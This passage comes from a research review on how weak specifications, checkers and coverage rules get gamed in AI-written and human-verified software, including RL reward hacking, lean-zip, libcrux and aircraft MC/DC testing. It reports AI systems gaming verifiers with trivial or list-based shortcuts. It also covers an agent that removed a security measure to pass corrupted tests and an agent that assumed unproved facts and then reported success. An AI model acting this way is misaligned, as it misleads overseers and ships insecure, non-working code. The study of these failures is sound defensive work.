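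The cowbell program is useless for packing cowbells, whereas the farm program gives the right area for every farm. Its only failing is that it defeats the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out algorithms for itself. Bursuc and colleagues partly guard against specifications that leak the algorithm by using "ghost" functions, which exist only for the verifier and cannot run as part of the program. They still expect some leakage, since a precise description of an answer often suggests how to compute it.

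Training would favour returning 0 because the reward does not depend on the problem description, even though the description is in the prompt. Suppose one attempt at Cowbell Packing is a real algorithm with a loop but lacks the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop and that Dafny needs for the proof. That attempt earns 0.1, while another that returns 0 earns 1, so GRPO makes the real algorithm less likely.

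The logged answers fit this account. They became much shorter early in training and then hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. But five tasks out of 265 are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from hacking. The untrained model also provides little basis for comparison, because it passed almost no tasks, with or without hacking.

### Better tasks and fewer passes

Tan addressed this by changing the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan dropped unfaithful and trivial tasks but allowed some leakage, which left 1,149 tasks. Contest problems had the lowest share kept, at 29% (196 of 677), compared with 66% of the tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people.

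| Training run | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Measure on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% | Average reward, one attempt |
| Filtered tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% | Average reward, one attempt |
| Filtered tasks, 30-billion-parameter model with error messages | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% | Share verified within four attempts |

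The drop from 58.1% to 24.7% does not measure how much hacking the filter prevented, because the filter removed easy tasks on purpose, the new tasks came from eight sources instead of one, and the model had to give its answers in a different format. A cleaner estimate would require reading all the programs that passed in the first run. The later fall to 9.7% is a separate problem, since rewards on the training tasks fell too. The average could even be 9.7% with no verified programs, if nearly all the programs compiled.

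The thesis's abstract describes the third run as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%. That run used a different model about four times as large, which could read Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. The larger model started at 5.4%, not 9.7%. The error messages seem to have done little to help the model correct failed attempts, because 87 of the 90 logged successes on held-out tasks came on the first attempt.

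Filtering also has a drawback that better filtering would not remove. Faithful tasks are harder and a weak model rarely passes them, so fewer groups of attempts contain both a pass and a failure. Tasks with weak specifications had been easy practice, and some of them probably did teach the model to write valid Dafny.

Results on the vericoding benchmark also suggest that weak specifications inflate success. Bursuc and colleagues report one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of that set and 18% of the other Lean tasks, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. In the main benchmark, 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of the tested models.

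### The same training with two checkers

Tan's experiments do not show whether the training or the tasks caused the useless passes. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, separated the two in a comparison that used logic puzzles instead of programs. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label is correct.

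A list of the eastbound trains by name also gets every label right, but it explains nothing and would not help with a new train. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars but keep their colours and other attributes. The rule about red cars still works after renaming, but the list fails because the names in it no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

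GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, regularly produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. Some of the shortcuts were plain lists. Others were written as rules but named individual cars, so that a train went east if it had this car, or that one, or another.

The shortcuts also became more common at higher reasoning settings and on harder tasks. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 on the ten harder levels. This pattern is consistent with a Goodhart effect but not with a mere mistake in the checker.

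GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than one training method, so comparing the two families is only suggestive. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the original checker, a gap between the model's scores under the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts and that a better check removed them without reducing optimization pressure. However, the experiment used only one kind of puzzle, in which arbitrary names make the better check unusually easy to build.

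### Protecting a specification from the model

A model that can edit the whole file can weaken a strong specification, which is easier than finding a weak one. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that removes the incentive to do this. Their system extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also searches for commands that tell the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove.

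A program that passes the verifier with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less. Cheating therefore never scores higher than an honest failure. Partial credit is based on a list of things to prove, which the system fixes before the model starts, so adding trivially true statements does not raise the score.

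With this reward, the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which a 35-billion-parameter model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the share reached 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% without this training. As these rates approach 100%, the proof is no longer the hard part, and the value of a verified program depends mostly on its specification.

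The audit can only confirm that the specification has not changed. If the Cowbell Packing specification were among the tasks, a program that returned 0 would earn the top score.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether verified programs come with working repairs. For each reported bug in a real Python project, the model had to write and verify a small formal program that captured the behaviour a fix required, and also change the project's code. At the best checkpoints, 88.1% of the formal programs verified, and 72.5% of the code changes passed the project's own hidden tests. Both figures rose during training when a second model helped finish the proofs. Without that helper, the verification rate still rose, but the repair rate showed no reliable trend. The proof covers the formal program and not the project's code, so a higher verification rate doesn't guarantee better repairs.

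### Vacuous passes in chip design

Hardware engineers dealt with empty passes long before language models wrote programs. They test chip designs with model checkers, which check every state a design can reach and report whether a property always holds. A typical property is that whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgment eventually follows.

If a wiring mistake blocks every request, the property that every request is eventually acknowledged still holds, because there are no requests to acknowledge. The engineers see a pass, although the part of the chip that sends acknowledgments may not work at all. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, explains that in general "if p, then eventually q" is vacuously true of any design in which p never occurs.

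According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues at IBM identified the problem for such properties and in 2001 published an efficient way to detect it. The method is to alter the property and run the model checker again. In the example, the engineer replaces "an acknowledgment eventually follows" with a statement that is always false. The altered property can hold only if no request ever arrives, so if it passes, the original pass was vacuous.

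If the altered property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run of the chip in which a request arrives. Because the original property passed, that run also contains an acknowledgment. The engineer can inspect the run to confirm that the original check covered a case with a request.

Kupferman and Vardi generalised this in 2003. They count a pass as vacuous if some part of the property makes no difference to the result. *LASA* explains that searching for such parts is usually practical, although it can be much harder when the same part appears several times in one property. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as standard. *Bounded Loops* finds no equivalent for the hand-written tests and scripts typically used to decide whether an AI agent has finished a job.

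The same trick shows that the empty-list program passed the ascending-order condition vacuously. The empty list still passes when "is no larger than" is replaced with a statement that is always false.

Replacing "the result is at least 0" with a false statement does not expose the cowbell program. The program then fails, which shows that the original requirement made a difference. That requirement rules out negative answers but allows far too many others.

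Vacuity is also a problem when a model writes both the specification and the proof. The model can write "ensures true", which guarantees nothing, or "requires false", which limits the guarantee to inputs that don't exist. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives both a reward of zero. Otherwise an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails to verify, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

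### Testing specifications with broken programs

Engineers can check whether a specification is too weak by testing it on mutants, which are copies of a correct program with small bugs added. If the specification accepts a mutant that gives wrong answers, it is too weak. For Cowbell Packing, any mutant that returns a wrong but non-negative number would reveal the problem. The farm specification would reject every mutant that computes a different area, which confirms that, although it leaked the answer, it did not allow a wrong one.

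*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses mutants to grade assertions, which are conditions that the computer checks at chosen points while a program runs. Models often write assertions that cannot fail, such as that a list has at least zero elements. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing assertions that hold when a correct program runs, but only 0.26 for assertions that reject mutants. Le-Anh and colleagues then trained models on assertions that had done well on both measures, and both scores improved.

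Le-Anh and colleagues keep only mutants that pass at least one test and fail at least one, because a program that fails every test is often too broken to be informative. But a specification can reject subtle bugs and still accept crude ones. For example, the ascending-order condition rejects a sorting program that leaves two numbers in the wrong order but accepts one that returns an empty list. If the specification will serve as a reward, it would make sense to add the crudest programs to the pool, such as one that always returns zero or nothing.

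Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, applied a similar test to whole specifications. Six models wrote specifications in the proof assistant Rocq for 164 short programming problems. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct input-output pair in a test suite (about 756 pairs per problem on average) and reject ten wrong pairs produced by mutants. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems.

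That figure is weaker evidence about the specifications than it seems. A specification counted as accepting a pair only if a language model could prove in Rocq that it did, and the proofs often failed. When Yang and colleagues tested specifications written by human experts on the correct pairs, with the same model writing the proofs, only 30% passed. Another 22% of Gemini's specifications never reached the proof stage because they did not compile.

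No specification that accepted all the correct pairs was shown to accept a wrong one. This is limited evidence that models rarely write weak specifications for such simple problems, because a wrong pair counted against a specification only if a model first judged that the specification accepted it and then proved it in Rocq. The prover often failed on correct pairs, so it could easily have missed some wrong pairs that a specification accepted.

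In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) later compared AI-written Lean specifications for 187 competition-style tasks with human-written ones and proved 180 of the pairs (96%) equivalent. This shows that current models can specify short functions well when the description settles what the function should do. The rise from Yang and colleagues' 28% doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different tasks and proof tools.

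### Tasks that contradict their tests

A checker can also require the wrong behavior. Coding agents usually receive a task description and a set of tests, and sometimes no program can satisfy both because someone made a mistake or tampered with the tests. Agents seldom point out the conflict. In one case Biyani and Dvijotham describe, an agent was asked to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier, but a corrupted test could pass only without it. The agent removed the measure and reported that all the tests passed.

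SpecGuard, presented in October 2026, looks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before a coding agent starts. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code and writes a Lean specification of the intended behaviour. It does not see the tests, because it might copy a corrupted requirement from them into the specification. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. If none could, the result is a proof that anyone can recheck without trusting the models.

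Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, after corrupting the tests. Depending on the model, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the conflicted tasks, while the same model, asked directly and given five votes, cleared 39.8%. Much of the difference arises because SpecGuard can abstain, which it did on 34.9% of these tasks. SpecGuard also raised false alarms on 6.0% of the tasks with nothing wrong, compared with 2.3% when the model was asked directly.

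SpecGuard found nine of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public projects, and proved eight of those nine. It gave no verdict on twelve and wrongly cleared one.

As with misformalized theorems, a proof is reliable evidence of a conflict only if the translation is faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 proved conflicts by hand and judged that 52 rested on faithful translations, two on weak ones and six on spurious ones. They also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts and found that 69% came from the step that connects the specification to the tests and none came from Lean's proof checking.

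SpecGuard would not have helped with Cowbell Packing, because a specification can be too weak without contradicting anything. A correct program for packing cowbells satisfies the requirement that the result be at least 0. Finding a specification that requires too little still takes mutants or a careful reader.

### Bugs that the tests had missed

Ordinary tests are no safer as a training target, because they check only some inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that if a bug affects one input in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

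The group, mostly at Stanford, also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench. In each case, the project's tests had accepted the faulty code, but the Lean specification rejected it and accepted the repaired version.

One of the bugs was in a function that lists derangements in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. A derangement rearranges a list so that no element stays in its original place. The faulty code compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given 2, 1, 3, it would accept 2, 3, 1, which differs from 1, 2, 3 in every place but leaves the 2 where it was. The bug has no effect if the list is already sorted.

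The Lean specification requires that every element has moved in any rearrangement the function accepts. It doesn't require the function to accept anything, so a function that rejects every rearrangement would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues left this gap deliberately, because they only needed to tell the faulty version from the repaired one, and both came from people who were trying to list derangements. Using the same specification as a reward for training a model would encourage the same kind of answer as Cowbell Packing.

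The six cases show that specifications can catch bugs that tests miss, but not how often this happens. Amrollahi and colleagues chose them for clarity from about twenty attempts and based each specification on an already known bug. In their larger experiment, two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, wrote programs for 342 short Lean tasks and then tried to prove each program that passed its tests either right or wrong. They proved none wrong, so the experiment found no bugs that the tests had missed. For most of these programs they found no proof either way, and Amrollahi and colleagues think the bulk of those are probably correct.

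They accept that models could exploit vacuous or incomplete specifications, and propose that human experts review each specification when building a benchmark. They argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended property in one place. That seems right, but expert reviewers can still miss a flaw, as they did in Lahiri's example, so specifications also need automatic tests.

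## Verified software and the failures its proofs did not cover

A benchmark task has one short program and one specification, but a software library can have thousands of functions, and its developers have to choose which ones to verify and what to prove about each. The claim that the library is secure then becomes the narrower claim that the chosen functions meet their specifications. The verification boundary separates the code covered by a machine-checked proof from the code that people trust without one, and anyone who uses the library runs both.

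### A theorem about compression

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had the AI model Claude convert zlib to Lean. zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it on zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem about the result, lean-zip, is that compressing data smaller than one gigabyte at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original exactly.

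De Moura (2026) summed this up in *Lean*, a talk from that March, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The claim about every possible input was slightly untrue because of the gigabyte limit, which Claude had picked to make the proof go through. De Moura expects such limits to disappear as AI and proof tools improve.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input. An encoder that copies its input behind a short header satisfies the theorem, as long as the decoder removes the header. zlib's format has a block type for uncompressed copies, and compression level 0 uses only that type. A model rewarded only for proving this theorem could therefore skip the compression, as Tan's model skipped the cowbells. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs, but this is true only of the statement proved.

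The omission is partly unavoidable, because no compressor can shrink every file and still allow exact recovery. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A compressor that shrank every n-bit file would have to give two of them the same output, and no decompressor could tell which to return. Compression works because the files people actually have are full of repetition, and "files people actually have" is about as hard to formalize as "text that looks aligned". Developers could still prove a weaker property, such as that the output is never more than slightly longer than the input. The lean-zip README from March contains no guarantee about output size, and its benchmarks measure speed.

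The theorem would also hold if the encoder and decoder misread the standard in the same way. Data would survive the round trip, but no other program could open the compressed file. zlib's tests guard against this for the inputs they contain. Senjak (2018) had addressed the problem more directly by formalizing the standard for the same format, Deflate, in Rocq (then called Coq) and proving that decompression reverses compression.

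Nobody seems to have exploited either gap. Morrison asked for a conversion of zlib, and Claude wrote one that compresses.

### Two bugs in 105 million runs

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that evidence that the code was verified would not lead the agent to give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in all. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

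One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, totals start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean released up to then.

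The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader. It reserved as much memory as the archive's header specified, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip tool compares the listed size with the real file size first. lean-zip's developers had proved nothing about the archive reader, although it is the first code to handle an untrusted ZIP file.

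The lack of memory errors is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the round-trip theorem, because Lean's type system prevents most such errors even in programs with no theorem about compression. A fuzzer that checks for crashes also wouldn't detect that a compressor only copied its input.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, develops the Rust libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. In February, Symbolic Software (2026), the firm of cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, published several vulnerabilities in the libraries and pointed out that Cryspen's marketing had promised "the highest level of assurance".

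*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the count to thirteen vulnerabilities and refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs". Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One, a mistake in byte order, caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, which numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter went back to zero and reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. Symbolic Software (2026) showed from the text of the standard that libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA digital signatures also compared part of each signature with the wrong limit.

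The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains three of them, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method, meant to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key.

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and stores some of them in a shortened form. To expand a shortened number x of d bits, the standard specifies multiplying x by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer usually rounds down, so programmers first add half the divisor, which here is half of 2ᵈ. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for shortening a number, where the divisor is 3,329.

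ML-KEM uses the one-bit case to encode the bits of a secret. A 0 should expand to 0 and a 1 to 1,665, halfway around the circle, but under Cryspen's specification they expand to 832 and 2,496. The recipient reads a number as 0 if it is closer to 0 and as 1 if closer to the halfway point. The recipient would still read 832 and 2,496 correctly, but adding 1 to either flips the bit. Encryption deliberately adds small random amounts, so many bits would flip. A program that matched this specification could have a valid proof and still garble the secret.

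Symbolic Software writes that the specification and the standard disagree on every input. This is true when the shortened numbers have 1, 4, 5 or 10 bits. With 11 bits, which ML-KEM also uses, the two formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0, so a few spot checks at that length could have missed the error.

The code that people ran used the correct formula. bshastry (2026) compared several ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, in about 181 million calls and found no differences. The wrong constant remained because nobody had proved that the code matched the specification. Cryspen's build settings told the proof assistant F* to accept that module without checking it, while the project's status file listed the module's correctness as verified. Any serious attempt at the proof would have failed and probably exposed the error.

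### A valid proof of code that did not work

A project at the German security company secunet produced wrong code with valid proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification, and prove properties of it. One agent wrote an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. Its code for deriving the encryption keys put two of the inputs in the wrong order.

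Every proof succeeded because the proofs covered errors such as reading outside an array, and nobody had specified the order of the inputs used to derive the new keys. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also appeared to work because it did not depend on those keys. The first encrypted packet then failed. Testing against independently written software caught an error that further work on the existing proofs would not have found.

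Other researchers have found the same gap in verified systems written by people. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), Fonseca's team switched off the feature that stops a repeated request from running twice, and the altered program still met its specification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

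### Cryspen's reply

On 12 February 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the guarantees extend only to verified modules, that not all of libcrux is verified yet, and that the rest needs ordinary testing and review. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs. One, in backup code for processors that lack a particular instruction, had led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025). Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the wrong constant in response.

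The strongest part of the reply is the record of HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan also worked on. It contains 245,000 lines of verified code, from which a tool generates C and assembly, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the small unverified part. If the proofs had prevented few bugs, one would expect most of the bugs to be in the much larger verified part.

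Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its website and repositories that week to describe its guarantees more precisely. The same day, the company published fixes and credited Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026).

Bhargavan and Symbolic Software disagree about whether the proofs were being run. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepted a change only after all the code had been reverified. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found that the build skipped slow proofs by default and that no automated run turned them back on. Both accounts could be accurate if the required check ran with the default settings. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentary that takes Kobeissi's side, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%.

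Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic software, and in May 2026 it released a direct competitor to Cryspen's hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) promotes the new library with benchmarks against hpke-rs. This interest is a reason to be careful with Kobeissi's account of Cryspen's motives. It matters less for the technical findings, since anyone can check the constant with a calculator and Cryspen fixed several of the other bugs. A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), argues that the tool that translates libcrux's Rust into F* leaves further gaps between the code that runs and the code that F* checks.

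### The comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure, but the two projects handled them differently. Kobeissi compared the projects on whether each one documents its verification boundary systematically, runs its proofs automatically and tells users what the proofs cover.

Amazon's library includes mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM whose developers publish a document on what their proofs leave out. A diagram in the document labels the gap between the specification and the desired behaviour "Is this what we wanted?" The developers have proved that each assembly routine computes the right result, but for the C code they have mostly proved that it stays within its memory and avoids errors such as integer overflow. According to the document, no machine-checked proof shows that the C code computes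 what the standard requires. A C function that filled its output with zeros could pass many of these proofs, so the developers rely on tests to rule that out.

This candour does not prevent mistakes. The April 2026 ICMC talk *Understanding Formal Verification* reported that the verification method chosen for mlkem-native had missed certain integer overflows, a type of error it was meant to catch. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, found another problem in a specification that required the output buffer to be either unchanged or full of zeros if encryption failed. The specification saved the buffer's address instead of its contents, so it compared the buffer with itself, and the "unchanged" condition was true whatever the code did.

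Users who read mlkem-native's document at least know to test the C code, while those who read Cryspen's status file would have thought a proof had made testing unnecessary.

### Errors inside the boundary

Most of the failures so far either were in unproved code or did not harm the running program. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) describe a worse case, where code that was supposed to be fully covered by proofs was still insecure.

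Researchers examined an implementation of a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret that shows it. The developers had used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, to prove that the protocol keeps the secret hidden and is sound, meaning that nobody can convince an honest verifier of a false statement. They had then generated the program from the proved model.

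Oechsner and colleagues found that both guarantees failed. The soundness proof was flawed, and they demonstrated an attack that made honest verifiers accept false statements. The formal definition of secrecy was also too weak for this kind of protocol, and the verifier could recover the secret. Some of these problems predated the EasyCrypt formalization, which inherited the definition and was based on a written proof with a gap of its own.

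Pereira also helped develop the original implementation, so the study is not fully independent of the work it criticises. However, a developer has little to gain from exaggerating faults in their own work, and the study is separate from the libcrux dispute.

### Unfinished coverage or a Goodhart effect

None of these bugs shows by itself that anyone neglected security to produce more proofs. An unproved archive reader looks the same whether its developers hadn't got to it yet or had avoided it because proofs elsewhere were easier and more impressive. A Goodhart effect requires that the wish to call the software "verified" changed what people worked on or what they stated.

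Ease influences what people prove. Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 verification set-ups in 24 open-source projects that used two tools, CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. Each tool runs some checks by default, but developers have to switch on others.

| Tool | Default checks in use | Optional checks in use |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 96.9% | 52.8% |
| Kani | 100% | 0% |

The defaults are unlikely to have matched what every project needed. Larger projects also had a smaller share of their functions covered. In 35 set-ups, the specification contained an error. One specification was meant to check a two-byte number, but a missing pair of brackets made it pass whenever the upper byte was not zero.

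Philipp's project shows a similar pattern. The agents proved that the code computed the right results for standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function, because their mathematics was simple enough to model. For every post-quantum method and every network protocol, they proved only the absence of run-time errors. The total of 49,280 successful proof obligations doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of proof. But Philipp reports the difference openly, and tested the less thoroughly proved code against official examples or other implementations.

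Proving code correct can also change the code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean, whose author asked language models to prove that its decoding table had the right size and never led to an invalid state. The models needed about 20 minutes, but had to rewrite the code that built the table because its original style made proofs difficult. The finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool. ImperialViolet doesn't blame the proofs, and Lean itself may account for most of the difference, but a team judged only on its proofs would have little reason to find the cause.

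Better evidence would come from a project's history. If developers had shifted effort toward what they could prove, unproved code would get fewer tests and reviews after the proofs began than before, and it would have more bugs than the same kind of code in libraries without proofs. The HACL* record can't show whether this happened, because code that handles differences between processors is prone to bugs in any library. Researchers could also count how often developers weaken a statement after failing to prove it. Strengthening or correcting a statement after a failed proof would be evidence against such a shift. None of these studies includes such a count.

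One change to libcrux shows why a count would need care. In March 2025 a developer replaced several commands that told F* to accept a claim without proof. One replacement stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. The build skipped that module, so F* never rejected the claim. The code now looked more fully proved, although nothing more had been checked. The error was more likely a copying mistake than a Goodhart effect, even though a Goodhart effect would look like this. The developer wrote the neighbouring 10-bit claim correctly, and the faulty line matches one for 1-bit numbers elsewhere in the file.

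The clearest Goodhart effect among these cases came from one of Philipp's AI agents. When it could not complete some proofs for ML-KEM, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against the practice. The agent then began marking pieces of code as outside the proof instead of proving that they met the specification. Philipp could not ban this outright, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, does have to stay outside the proof. A person therefore still reviews which code the agent excludes.

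## Test coverage rules for aircraft software

Coverage rules for aircraft software apply to tests, unlike the checkers in earlier sections, which apply to programs and proofs. A coverage tool records which parts of the code the tests have exercised and checks whether that meets the rule. Developers write both the tests and the code, so they can satisfy the rule by writing better tests or by writing code that needs fewer of them.

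### What MC/DC requires

Developers of airborne software usually get it approved by following the standard DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B (1992). The standard sorts software into levels according to how dangerous a failure would be. Only tests for level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic, have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is a guide to MC/DC for engineers and certifiers.

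A decision is an expression that is either true or false, such as "(A and B) or C". Its conditions are the parts that "and" and "or" connect, here A, B and C. Under MC/DC, the tests must make every decision and condition true at least once and false at least once, and must show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own. To show this for A, a tester can run two tests that differ only in A and give the decision different outcomes.

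The rule is meant to show that testing has been thorough. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the statistical methods used to judge the quality of physical parts do not work for software, and that conclusions about software are risky unless someone tests every possible input. Structural coverage is a substitute for testing every input. If no test has shown that a condition matters, the condition may be wrong or may not belong in the program.

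MC/DC is also a compromise between thorough testing and a manageable number of tests. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations of true and false, but MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests. Chilenski and Miller, then working at Boeing and Rockwell's Collins avionics business, made an early published case for it in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994).

### Four tests or three for the same logic

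In an invented example, a warning should sound if a door is open (A) or the crew presses a test button (C). A programmer has wrongly made an open door count only while the engines are running (B), so the code computes "(A and B) or C". The table gives the values of A, B and C in order, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Does the code sound the warning? | Should it sound? | Needed for one decision | Needed for split code |
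|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FTF | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| TFF | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the programmer writes the logic as one decision, MC/DC requires all four tests. TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFF and TFT only in C, and the code's output changes each time. TFF is unavoidable because B can affect the output only when the door is open and nobody is pressing the button. TFF also reveals the fault, because the code stays silent while the door is open.

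The programmer could instead write two lines, "x = A and B" followed by "x or C". The program behaves as before, but MC/DC now applies to each line separately. The first line needs tests where A and B are both true, where only A is true and where only B is true. The second needs tests where only x is true, where only C is true and where neither is true. The tests TTF, FTF and TFT cover all six cases.

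These three tests give full coverage, and the warning is correct in all of them. In TFT the engines are off, so the code ignores the open door, but the button sounds the warning anyway. The coverage tool counts this as a test of B because B changed x, but someone who checks only the warning can't see the difference.

Neither version protects against the opposite mistake of leaving out a condition. Suppose the engines should matter but the programmer forgot them, so the code computes "A or C". The tests TTF, FTF and FTT cover this code fully, and the output is right each time. A rule based on the code can't require a test of a condition that the code doesn't contain.

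### Experiments with avionics software

*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008) measured the effect of splitting decisions in six avionics systems that were in production or close to it. Some managed cockpit displays and others selected flight guidance modes. For each system, the researchers made a split version, with simple decisions and many intermediate variables, and a combined version, with fewer, more complex decisions. They used a model checker to generate tests that achieved the highest possible MC/DC on the split version, then ran those tests on the combined version.

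Coverage fell by 29.5% on average when tests for the split version were run on the combined version. In the worst case, it fell from 100% to 13.6%. The other five systems lost about 18% on average, counting each system equally. Two toy examples lost less than 1%, so trying the method on small programs could easily have hidden the problem.

Lower coverage matters only if the tests also find fewer faults. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, tested whether they do on four of the same systems. They made up to 8,145 mutants, or faulty copies, of each version, as in the tests of specifications described earlier, and counted how many of the faults changed an output in at least one test.

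| System | Tests needed, split code | Tests needed, combined code | Faults found, split code | Faults found, combined code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
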